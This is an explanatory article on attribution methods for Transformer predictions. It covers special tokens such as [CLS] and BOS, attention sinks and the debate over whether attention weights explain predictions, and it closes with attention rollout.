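# Attribution Methods for Transformer Predictions and Their Handling of Special Tokens

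## What does it mean to attribute a Transformer's prediction to its input?

An attribution method gives each part of a model's input a number, called an attribution score, for how much that part contributed to the model's output. For a Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, the parts are tokens, which are the words, word pieces and markers that the model processes as single units. If a classifier labels the review "dull plot, but very funny" as positive, an attribution method might give "funny" a high score and "dull" a negative one.

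People compute such scores mostly to find out why a model went wrong, or whether it relies on something it ought to ignore. Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 7*, give the example of a model that continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". A high score on "cabinets" would suggest that the model matched the verb to the wrong noun. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses "attribution" more broadly, distinguishing feature attribution, which concerns the input, from data attribution, which concerns training examples, and component attribution, which concerns the model's internal parts. Token scores are feature attribution, although several methods use the model's internal parts to compute them.

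Attributing a Transformer's prediction to its input is hard because the model mixes information from its tokens many times before producing an output. Some of these tokens are special markers that the user never typed.

### From text to logits

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. Later Transformers differ in size and detail, but they perform their operations in much the same order.

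A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the vocabulary, starts with a base set that can spell out all the training text and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. *BERT* (2018), which introduced a widely used text classifier, reports a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), on Meta's language models, reports 128,000. Tokens can be parts of words. Mindful Modeler's blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* splits the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" into eight tokens, including "usty", "ab" and two copies of " Kr". An attribution method scores each copy of " Kr" separately, so anyone who wants a score for "Krusty" has to combine the scores for " Kr" and "usty".

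The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of 512 numbers in the original Transformer and 16,384 in the largest Llama 3. It also needs the order of the tokens, which the original Transformer supplied by adding a pattern of sines and cosines to each embedding. Each position then has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two blocks, attention and a small feed-forward network known as an MLP.

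Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the model computes a query, a key and a value, all by multiplication with learned matrices. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d the length of a key, the operation is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

To compute attention for a single position, the model takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it may attend to, and divides each result by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Without that division, the products would grow with d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this would push the softmax into regions where its gradients almost vanish. The softmax turns the scaled products into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.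 Because the weights must sum to 1, a position cannot attend to nothing, which bears on attention sinks, the tokens that receive large attention weights whatever their meaning.

Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, and combines their outputs with another matrix. The original Transformer had 8 heads per layer. The smaller BERT model has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, or 144 in total, and the largest Llama 3 model has 128 in each of 126 layers, or more than 16,000. A plot of one head's attention therefore shows very little of what such a model does.

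The MLP works on each position separately. In the original design, it computes max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where x is the vector at that position. So if the word "funny" affects a prediction at another position, the effect must have travelled through attention. The route may be indirect, though. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "funny" already contains information from neighbouring positions, and a head in a later layer that attends to it picks up that information too.

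Normalisation keeps the vectors at a steady scale. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm, the variant in Llama models, only divides by the root mean square. Both complicate attribution because the divisor depends on the whole vector, so the effect of one token's contribution on the output depends on all the other tokens' contributions.

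At the end the model multiplies the final vector at some position by an output matrix, which yields one logit, a raw score, for each class or each possible next token. A last softmax turns logits into probabilities. For the Krusty Krab question, the blog post's model gave "No" a probability of about 36% as the next token. Since the residual stream is a running sum, a logit is one too:

logit = u · (embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs)

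where u is the column of the output matrix for the class or token in question. This holds exactly only if one treats the divisors in the normalisation steps as fixed numbers. It is the main reason to hope that a prediction can come apart into contributions at all.

### Encoders, decoders and the tokens nobody typed

BERT is an encoder, so each position can attend to all the others, both before and after it. It was trained to predict a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens from the context on both sides, with most of those tokens replaced by a [MASK] token. GPT and Llama are decoders, which produce text from left to right, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Decoders set the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their attention weights zero.

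For both kinds of model, the tokenizer or the chat format adds special tokens to the text. These tokens have a function rather than a meaning. The Llama entries below follow Meta's developer documentation page *Llama 3.1*.

| Special token | Where it occurs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | BERT, first position | Its final vector feeds the classifier |
| [SEP] | BERT, after each text | Ends a text and separates it from a second one, such as a question from a passage |
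| [MASK] | BERT, in training | Stands in for a hidden token |
| Beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) | Llama, first position | Marks the start of the prompt |
| End-of-text token | Llama base models | Stops generation |
| Pair of header markers | Llama chat models | Enclose the role of the next message: system, user, assistant or tool |
| End-of-turn token | Llama chat models | Closes a message |
| End-of-message token | Llama 3.1 | Signals a pause for a tool call |
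| Message-start and message-end markers | ChatML, OpenAI's chat format, also in Qwen3 | Enclose each message together with its role |
| Padding token | BERT and Llama | Brings the texts in a batch to equal length |

Special tokens can outnumber the words in a short prompt. Meta's sample prompt asking for the capital of France has nine special tokens around a six-word question. It ends with the header for the assistant's reply, so the model predicts the first word of its answer at a position in the template, not at a word of the question. Templates also differ in their first token. In *Dropping the Anchor* (2026), a paper on attention over long texts, the Llama template opens with BOS and the Qwen3 template opens with an ordinary message-start marker. The paper warns that the tokenizer must not add a second BOS to the Llama template. An attribution experiment with that mistake would produce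 scores for a prompt that nobody uses.

[CLS] and BOS both come first in the input, but only [CLS] carries information about the text that follows. The first position in a decoder can attend only to itself, so at every layer the BOS vector is the same whatever the text says. [CLS] can attend to the entire text from the first layer on, and fine-tuning trains it to summarise that text for the classifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still presents this as the standard way to classify with an encoder, while noting evidence that the summary discards useful information from other tokens and layers. Credit assigned to [CLS] in a late layer is therefore partly credit for words. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (Cui and Fan, 2026) describes the same difficulty in image models: once [CLS] has gathered information from patches of the picture, its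 share of the credit is hard to pass back to individual patches.

### Choosing what to explain

Let f(x) be the output of interest for an input x of n tokens. An attribution method returns one score per token, φ₁ to φₙ. The scores depend on f, for which there are three usual choices.

One quantity to attribute is a logit. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* (2025) describes methods that redistribute the logit of the prediction through the network, on the grounds that this value relates directly to the prediction. A probability is closer to what users see, but it depends on all the logits and changes little with them when it is near 0 or 1. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and a token raises the logit of the positive one by 1. If the two logits would otherwise be equal, the probability of "positive" rises from 0.50 to 0.73. If the positive logit already leads by 5, the same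 increase raises the probability only from 0.993 to 0.998.

Attributing the difference between two logits addresses the narrower question of why the model predicts one output rather than another. For the sentence about the key and the cabinets, the difference would be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Much of the context raises both logits because it makes some verb likely, and the subtraction cancels that shared increase. If the target were the logit of "are" alone, those same tokens would receive credit for making a verb likely.

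### Removing tokens and balancing the books

The simplest score of all is the leave-one-out score. One runs the model on the full text, removes or masks a single token, runs it again, and takes the difference:

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Leave-one-out needs n extra runs for a text of n tokens. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) noted in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that leave-one-out and attention-based explanations were still the most common in language processing, while much of machine learning had adopted Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing credit.

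Leave-one-out measures a real effect, but it does not divide credit among the inputs. Cui and Fan illustrate this with a couple who have a child. Without the man there would be no child, so he gets full credit. The woman gets full credit for the same reason, so the scores add up to two children when there is only one.

Conservation is the property that rules this out. It requires the scores to add up to the output:

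φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x)

or, in many methods, to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is a baseline, a reference input that stands for absent information. (When the method is Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from the baseline to the input, the usual name for the property is completeness.) The baseline matters because a model rarely outputs zero when it has nothing to go on. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, fed an entirely black image to an object detector and still got boxes and class scores out of it. For text, a row of padding tokens, a row of [MASK] tokens or a set of zero vectors could all serve, and each choice gives different scores.

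Conservation is only bookkeeping. A method that assigned the entire logit to BOS and zero to every word would satisfy it perfectly.

### Faithfulness and the deletion test

Attribution scores should also be faithful, meaning they should reflect what the model used rather than what looks plausible to people. If a sentiment classifier has learned to rely on exclamation marks, a faithful method will highlight them, and a reader may conclude that the method is broken.

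The literature does not always distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, compared three methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using sentences from film reviews. Integrated Gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers, often highlighted [CLS], punctuation and stopwords, which Kancharla considered a weakness. But Kancharla judged faithfulness by inspecting whether the highlighted tokens matched features that "plausibly influence the model's prediction", which is close to a test of plausibility. This leaves open whether rollout misrepresented the model or correctly showed that it relies on special tokens.

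The deletion test tries to settle such matters by running the model itself. One ranks the tokens by score, masks them from the highest down, and measures how fast the prediction changes. If the ranking is good, the model's confidence should drop early or its prediction should flip; *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) treats this as the sign of an ideal attribution. In *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, Cui and Fan (2026) ran a version of the test on CLIP, a model that matches captions to images. For 1,000 samples, they removed five caption tokens one at a time, in descending order of score, and measured the similarity between caption and image as they went.

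A common summary of the result is the AOPC, short for area over the perturbation curve. It is the average drop in the predicted probability p as the top-ranked tokens disappear:

AOPC = (1/K) × [(p₀ − p₁) + (p₀ − p₂) + … + (p₀ − p_K)]

Here p₀ is the probability on the full text, p_k is the probability with the top k tokens masked, and the final score is an average over many texts. Suppose the probability starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.70, 0.40 and 0.30 as three tokens are masked in turn. The drops from p₀ are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.60, and the AOPC is their mean, 0.43. Another method might pick the same three tokens in a worse order, so that the probability falls to 0.88, 0.85 and then 0.30, which gives an AOPC of 0.22. Higher is better, but scores from different papers are often not comparable because papers differ in how many tokens they mask and what they replace them with. The test is also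 flawed in principle, because text with many masked tokens is unlike anything the model normally reads.

### Three families with loose borders

Feature-based methods change the input tokens, or differentiate the output with respect to them, and score each token by how the output responds. Process-based methods trace contributions through the model's internal steps and score each token by its contribution to the output. Game-theoretic methods treat tokens as players in a cooperative game, where a payoff function assigns a value to each subset of players, or coalition. A token's score is its Shapley value, which is its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the players could join.

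These labels are not standard, and Kancharla is right that the field has no "single universal taxonomy". The first two labels come from Cui and Fan, whose paper on baselines puts perturbation methods under "others". It also puts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) there, although LRP passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and so fits the definition of a process-based method rather well. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, also by Cui and Fan, sorts Transformer methods into four different groups. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) places Shapley values among methods that remove inputs, and treats attention-based and gradient-based methods as separate categories. *Transformer-specific Interpretability*, by Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), instead separates techniques that work on any model from those that exploit the structure of the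 Transformer.

Gradient methods belong to both of the first two families, feature-based and process-based. A gradient with respect to an input token measures the response to a change in the input, but computing it requires working backwards through every layer. Generic Attention-model Explainability (GAE), the method Cui and Fan analyze in *Unraveling*, weights each layer's attention by its gradient and then multiplies across layers. They call it both gradient-based and process-based.

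The third family also overlaps with the others. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) computes Shapley values using a payoff function built from attention weights, which are internal to the model. Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026) recast gradients and LRP as a two-player game that doesn't use Shapley values. So it is safer to describe a method by what it computes than by its family.

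### Three tokens and one logit

Attribution methods can give different results even for a toy model, such as a decoder that classifies film reviews with a single attention head and no MLP, normalisation or residual connection. The model makes its prediction at one position, the readout position, which attends to three tokens: BOS, "dull" and "funny". Each token's value vector, after multiplication by the output matrix, adds a certain amount to the "positive review" logit per unit of attention. The token's contribution is that amount times its attention weight.

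| Token | Attention weight | Effect of its value on the logit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.80 | +0.1 | +0.08 |
| "dull" | 0.05 | −2 | −0.10 |
| "funny" | 0.15 | +2 | +0.30 |
| Total | 1.00 | | +0.28 |

The logit is 0.28, so the model leans slightly towards "positive". Judged by attention weight, BOS is the most important token. It receives four fifths of the attention, and because the weights must sum to 1, at most a fifth is left for "funny" and "dull". Judged by contribution, "funny" is the most important. It adds more than the whole of the final logit, while "dull" lowers the total. BOS still contributes 0.08, more than a quarter of the logit, even though it starts every review, good or bad. It is therefore unclear which of the three tokens deserves the credit for the prediction.

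## Why do Transformers attend so much to tokens with little meaning?

The toy model's attention weight of 0.80 on BOS is realistic, since trained Transformers often give most of their attention to a few tokens with very little meaning. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) was an early, careful study of this, which measured the attention weights of every head in the smaller BERT model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to [SEP]. Most passages had 128 tokens, two of them [SEP], so an even spread would have given the pair about 1/64. Heads in the early layers favoured [CLS] instead, and heads in the deepest layers favoured full stops and commas.

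Clark and colleagues suggested that a word attends to [SEP] when a head's function does not apply to it. They called this a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. In one head in layer 8, for example, the direct object of a verb attends to that verb, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues doubted another explanation, that [SEP] collects a summary of its text for other heads to use. To collect a summary, the [SEP] positions would have to attend to the text, but they gave more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other.

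They then computed how strongly a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's training loss. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, these gradients are very small for [SEP]. Attending slightly more or less to it hardly changes the output, as expected of a no-op. But a gradient only describes the effect of small changes, not what would happen if the contribution of [SEP] were removed altogether. Later experiments of this kind on decoders have given the no-op hypothesis much less support.

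### The first token of a decoder

In decoders, the favoured token is usually the first one. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named this phenomenon the "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted models to process endless streams of text while keeping only the keys and values of recent tokens in memory. This fails once the first few tokens drop out of memory, but works if they are kept along with the recent ones. They also trained two 160-million-parameter models, one of them with a dedicated sink token at the start of every training sample. To remain stable, the ordinary model needed several initial tokens in memory, while the other needed only its sink token.

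*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in which a 15-billion-parameter model gave the first token 46.7% of the attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, counts a token that receives high attention as a sink only if that attention does not match what the token contributes. This definition is a little awkward because researchers still dispute whether sinks contribute anything.

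### How a head can do nothing

The usual explanation starts with the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 at every position. This is a problem for a head that links objects to verbs, because most positions have no such link. Spreading the weights evenly would not help, because the head would then output the average of all the value vectors, which is not zero. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) found that the value vectors of ordinary tokens in Llama 3.1 8B have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with one another, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. If all these vectors had length 1, the average of a great many of them would still have length √0.2, or about 0.45, so the head would add a sizeable unwanted vector at every position.

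A token with a short value vector solves the problem. Suppose ordinary value vectors have length 1 and the one for BOS has length 0.05. A head that gives BOS 0.95 of its attention then has an output no longer than 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1, or just under 0.1, and the residual stream passes through almost unchanged. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved a converse. If a head gives a sink at least 1 − ε of its attention, and its output is no longer than δ, then the sink's value vector v must satisfy

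‖v‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

where V is the length of the longest value vector. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and V = 1, the limit is about 0.16. A head therefore cannot switch itself off through a strong sink unless the sink has a short value vector.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head of this kind in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. Of the value vectors plotted in the paper, the apostrophe's was the longest and BOS's the shortest, so the head has a large effect after an apostrophe and very little effect elsewhere.

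### Very large activations at the first position

This explains why a sink is useful, but not how so many heads come to attend to the same token. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token's key in Llama 3 8B is also much shorter than other keys. It still scores highly because it points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

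The direction seems to come from a handful of extreme numbers. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that the median entry in the residual stream of Llama 2 7B has a size of about 0.2, while up to four entries are far larger, the largest about 2,600. These entries always occurred in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how such numbers arise and lead to a sink. The first position can attend only to itself, so attention there amounts to a fixed linear map, which turns the vector towards one direction. One or two early MLP blocks greatly amplify any vector that points that way. The residual stream carries the result through the middle layers, until blocks near the end subtract it.

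Normalisation then removes almost everything specific to the token. If a vector has 4,096 entries, two with sizes of 2,600 and 1,500 and the rest about 0.2, its root mean square is about 47. Dividing by that gives roughly 55 and 32 for the large entries and 0.004 for the others, whereas an entry of 0.2 in an ordinary vector would become about 1. The normalised vector is therefore nearly the same in every prompt, so each head computes nearly the same key from it. In some heads the queries lie close to this key, and those heads develop a sink.

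The first token's meaning has little effect on whether it produces these large activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in each of seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of tokens in the vocabulary produced them when placed first. Full stops and newlines can produce them too, because in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves, much like the first token, which can attend only to itself.

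Sinks usually arise through large activations, but apparently not always. The same group trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters and varied the design. Adding a normalisation step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of sink heads barely changed, falling from 46.0% to 44.7%. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace sinks to an earlier cause. Averaging value vectors changes their variance, and the first token has no other tokens to average with, so its variance differs from the start. They could create sinks at arbitrary positions by altering which tokens a position may attend to or by amplifying the variance of a chosen token's vector.

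### When sinks emerge

Gu and colleagues approached the matter by training small language models from scratch, varying the optimisation, the data, the loss function and the architecture. They counted sinks with a threshold. For each head, one averages the attention that the first token receives across positions, and the head counts as a sink head if the average exceeds ε, which they set at 0.3:

sink rate = (number of heads with average attention to the first token above ε) / (number of heads)

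The threshold makes the measure somewhat coarse. A head with an average of 0.29 counts for nothing and one with 0.31 counts in full.

Gu and colleagues found sinks in small models and even on random sequences of tokens. The sinks emerged during pre-training, after effective optimisation on enough data, and were weaker at small learning rates and stronger with weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters. Changing the loss function or the data could also move the sink away from the first position. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same tendencies with learning rate and weight decay in larger models. Their sink rate was 46.0% in the standard set-up, 18.6% with a quarter of the learning rate and 33.8% without weight decay.

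Their most telling experiment replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each token separately, so the weights need not sum to 1. A head can then give every token a weight near zero, and no sinks emerged in models of up to 1 billion parameters. This strongly supports the softmax explanation. Sinks also became rare when Sun, Canziani and colleagues gave each head a gate that could shut off its output depending on the text. However, when *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tried an extra learnable sink, several heads still gave the first token a lot of attention.

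Barbero and colleagues asked how attention sinks help the model as a whole. If attention mixes information between positions too often, the vectors at those positions become hard to tell apart, which they call over-mixing. A head that attends to BOS mixes very little, so sinks should reduce over-mixing, and deeper models and longer contexts should need them more. In Gemma 7B, they changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they removed BOS, though part of the difference may arise because a model that has always had a BOS can break down without one.

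Their measurements on Llama 3.1 fit the prediction about size. They used a stricter threshold of 0.8 and 170 prompts.

| Model | Heads | Share of heads above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 45.97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73.49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78.29% |

The last figure is a percentage of heads, but the paper's introduction describes it as almost 80% of the attention. The figure implies that BOS receives at least 0.78 × 0.8, or about 63%, of the attention in the largest model, and the true share could well be near 80%.

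The evidence on context length is more mixed. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks with a context of 128 tokens and many more with longer ones. In much larger models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found similar sink rates with maximum lengths of 256 and 4,096 tokens (42.1% and 46.0%). When they computed the loss only on predictions after the first 2,048 tokens, the sink rate fell to 1.2%. They concluded that sinks mainly help a head ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that long contexts make sinks necessary, although both groups agree that a sink limits how much information a position takes in from other positions.

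To test whether BOS itself is special, Barbero and colleagues trained one small model with BOS always in first place and another without it. Removing BOS from the first model's input cut its sink rate from 90.84% to 0.05% and raised its loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The second model formed sinks in about 65% of its heads, on whatever token came first. A leave-one-out score for BOS can therefore reflect the model's collapse and reveal very little about the prediction. In a prompt without BOS, an ordinary first word may receive a large share of the attention just because it is first.

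### Does a sink contribute anything?

Deleting a sink's contribution changes a decoder's predictions a good deal, so the sink is not a strict no-op. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose steadily. Ohashi (大橋) and colleagues (2026), in *注意機構における Attention Sink のバイアス項的解釈*, a Japanese paper that interprets sinks as bias terms, measured the vector that the first token adds at other positions in five models. In most layers, it was between 0.2 and 0.5 times as long as the combined contribution of all the other tokens in a 512-token text. Although a sink's value vector is short, its very large attention weight can still make its contribution noticeable.

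The attention sink's contribution may be constant across texts. Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero, and the model's perplexity became infinite while its average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set the activations to their averages over other texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model therefore needs these activations, but they don't have to depend on the text. Ohashi and colleagues ran a similar test on the sink's contribution, comparing the effect of deleting it with that of replacing it with a fixed, precomputed vector for each layer.

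| Model | Original perplexity | Increase with fixed vectors | Increase with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.94 | 0.16 | 2.38 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.00 | 0.28 | 1.75 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.44 | 7.31 | 4.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.25 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.81 | 6.81 | 58.19 |

For Mistral and Llama 2, a constant vector works almost as well as the sink's actual vector, but for the two Qwen models it is worse than using no vector at all. Ohashi and colleagues suggest that in Pythia, whose attention layers have explicit bias terms, those terms may supply the constant part while the sink supplies something more variable. Qwen2.5 also has such terms but Qwen3 does not, so they cannot fully explain the Qwen results. Another possible explanation is that Qwen models do not normally use a BOS token. The sink may then have been whatever word opened the text, and its vector would differ between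 texts until the large activations dominated it. In Qwen3 8B this happens about a fifth of the way through the network, which fits the finding that almost all the damage from the fixed vectors is in the first 30% of layers.

If the constant view is right, the sink's contribution is a property of the model rather than the input, like the intercept in a regression. The 0.08 that BOS adds to the logit in the toy model would then be part of the prediction's starting point, before the words shift it. Reading it as evidence that something in this review was positive would be misleading.

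Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue instead that sinks actively suppress information. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's value vector has a cosine similarity of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, so it points slightly against them. Many small attention weights on ordinary words add up to a drift in the words' common direction, and the sink cancels some of it. When they set the sink's value to zero, the weak outputs of a head they examined all fell into that common direction. They also found that a head's output is shortest when the sink receives somewhat less than all of the attention, and took this as a further sign that the sink's vector opposes the others. However, their formula gives the same result for a sink vector at right angles to the others, which weakens this argument.

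The rise in perplexity does not show which view is right either, since deleting a useful constant would also raise it. The two views are largely compatible. In each head, the value vector of BOS is the same in every text and only the attention weight on it can vary, but that vector can still point against the value vectors of the words.

That weight affects the output in the toy model. Removing BOS and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 gives "dull" a weight of 0.25 and "funny" 0.75, which raises the logit from 0.28 to 1.00. The leave-one-out score of BOS is therefore −0.72, although its direct contribution is +0.08. On the suppression view, this negative score correctly measures how much the sink reduces the words' influence. Someone who holds the constant view would rather keep BOS in place and score only the words.

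### Sinks that carry a label or a summary

Sinks later in the text may also label tokens. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) calls this mechanism "catch, tag, and release". A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens and adds the same vector to each of them, which later layers can use as a label. The paper's mathematical example is a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator. Given 4, 9, [SEP], 2, 6, the first layer labels the 2 and the 6, and the second attends only to labelled tokens and returns 4. Without the labels, the second layer could not distinguish these numbers from the 4 and the 9, and averaging all four would give 5.25. A method that counts only direct contributions would miss the separator's role, because the answer depends on the separator even though it contributes no number to the average.

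The evidence from real models is weaker. In Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, tokens formed clusters according to which of two sinks they had attended to, and similar clusters remained many layers later. This shows that a label is present, but not that the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues also found that compressed versions of the model benefited more from worked examples in the prompt when the compression preserved the sinks, but the compression methods differed in other ways too. The researchers do not extend their claim to the first token, for which they accept the older explanations.

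Image models contain more than one kind of sink. In DINOv2, Fesser and colleagues found some with value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, mostly in early and middle layers, and others with value vectors of normal length that added nearly the same vector everywhere. Setting the value to zero made little difference for the first kind but a clear difference for the second. The two kinds cannot be distinguished from an attention map. A shared contribution also need not contain information about the image. Some versions of DINOv2 have extra tokens, called registers, that attract much of the attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced these tokens' vectors in every layer with averages over 10,000 images, and the largest model's accuracy stayed at 87.0%. For models that combine images and text, however, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink encodes global information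 that affects the output.

Full stops and commas in a language model are a harder case than BOS, because they can attend to everything before them. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation sinks often gather information from the preceding words, so they are not always just a place for spare attention. If the toy review had a full stop and another sentence after "funny", a high score on that full stop might really be credit for "funny".

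## Can attention weights show which tokens mattered?

Attention weights take less computation to obtain than any other attribution score, because the model already produces them when it makes a prediction. Papers on language models have long coloured each word by its weight and treated the darkest words as the reasons for the prediction. Attention sinks make this interpretation doubtful, since it would give BOS 80% of the credit in the toy model. But the best-known dispute over attention as an explanation concerned an older kind of model and did not involve sinks.

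### "Attention is not Explanation" and the reply

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the network's vectors for each word, and a classifier uses that average to make a prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explain the predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

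Neither expectation held consistently. Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. On sentences from film reviews, attention had a tau of about 0.4 with gradient scores and 0.34 with leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, both figures were about 0.1. Gradient and leave-one-out scores usually agreed much better with each other than with attention. But in a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer, attention's tau with gradient scores on the film reviews rose to 0.69. Jain and Wallace therefore suspected that agreement was lower in the BiLSTM because it mixes information between words. The attention weight applies to a vector that may contain information from the whole text, but the coloured picture shows it on a single word.

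They then changed the weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original attention fell mostly on "waste" and the alternative mostly on "was", yet the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive in both cases. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. A few words tend to determine the prediction for these notes, and moving attention away from those words did change it.

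Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but not the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, after detaching the weights from the parts of the model that compute them. Many different sets of weights over a 179-word review can produce the same single-number output, so finding one is unsurprising and does not show that a trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it is not the only one.

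Their own experiments first tested whether each dataset needed attention, by forcing the model to attend equally to every word. On one set of news articles, the model's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, only fell from 0.964 to 0.960. Manipulating attention on such a dataset reveals little, because the task does not need it. They also took the attention weights of a trained BiLSTM and imposed them on a small network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes, this network reached an F1 of 0.753 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. So the BiLSTM's attention contained information about the words that a different kind of model could use.

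Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while attending differently. On long film reviews, the second model was as accurate as the original, with clearly different attention. However, the small network did worse on those reviews with the second model's weights, scoring an F1 of 0.700 against 0.905 with the original weights. On notes about anaemia, it did equally well with either set. They conceded that the existence of such models should worry anyone who hopes to find "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights.

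The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that attention in these models agrees poorly with other measures of token importance and that a model can reach the same predictions with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained attention is not arbitrary, which is a weaker property than faithfulness.

In a Transformer, the mixing that Jain and Wallace suspected happens again at every layer, so each position should correspond even less closely to the word that was originally there. Attention weights can also fail to reflect what decides an output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model told not to use a certain word. When the model had a strong tendency to use the word, the word's mention in the instruction received on average 1.1% of the attention if the model disobeyed and 1.2% if it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.6%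 in both cases.

### Attention rollout

A weight in a late layer refers to a position, and the vector at that position is already a mixture. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace such weights back to the input tokens. For each layer, one averages the attention matrices of all heads into a single matrix A, in which row i holds the weights that position i gives to the others. One then mixes in the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and multiplies the results across the L layers:

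Â = ½A + ½I

R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, which preserves each position's own vector. If X holds the vectors of all positions and we ignore the value matrices, a layer turns X into X + AX, or (I + A)X. Halving I + A makes each row sum to 1 again. The entry of R in row i and column j is the sum, over all paths from input token j to position i, of the product of the weights along each path. For a classifier such as BERT, the row for [CLS] gives the token scores.

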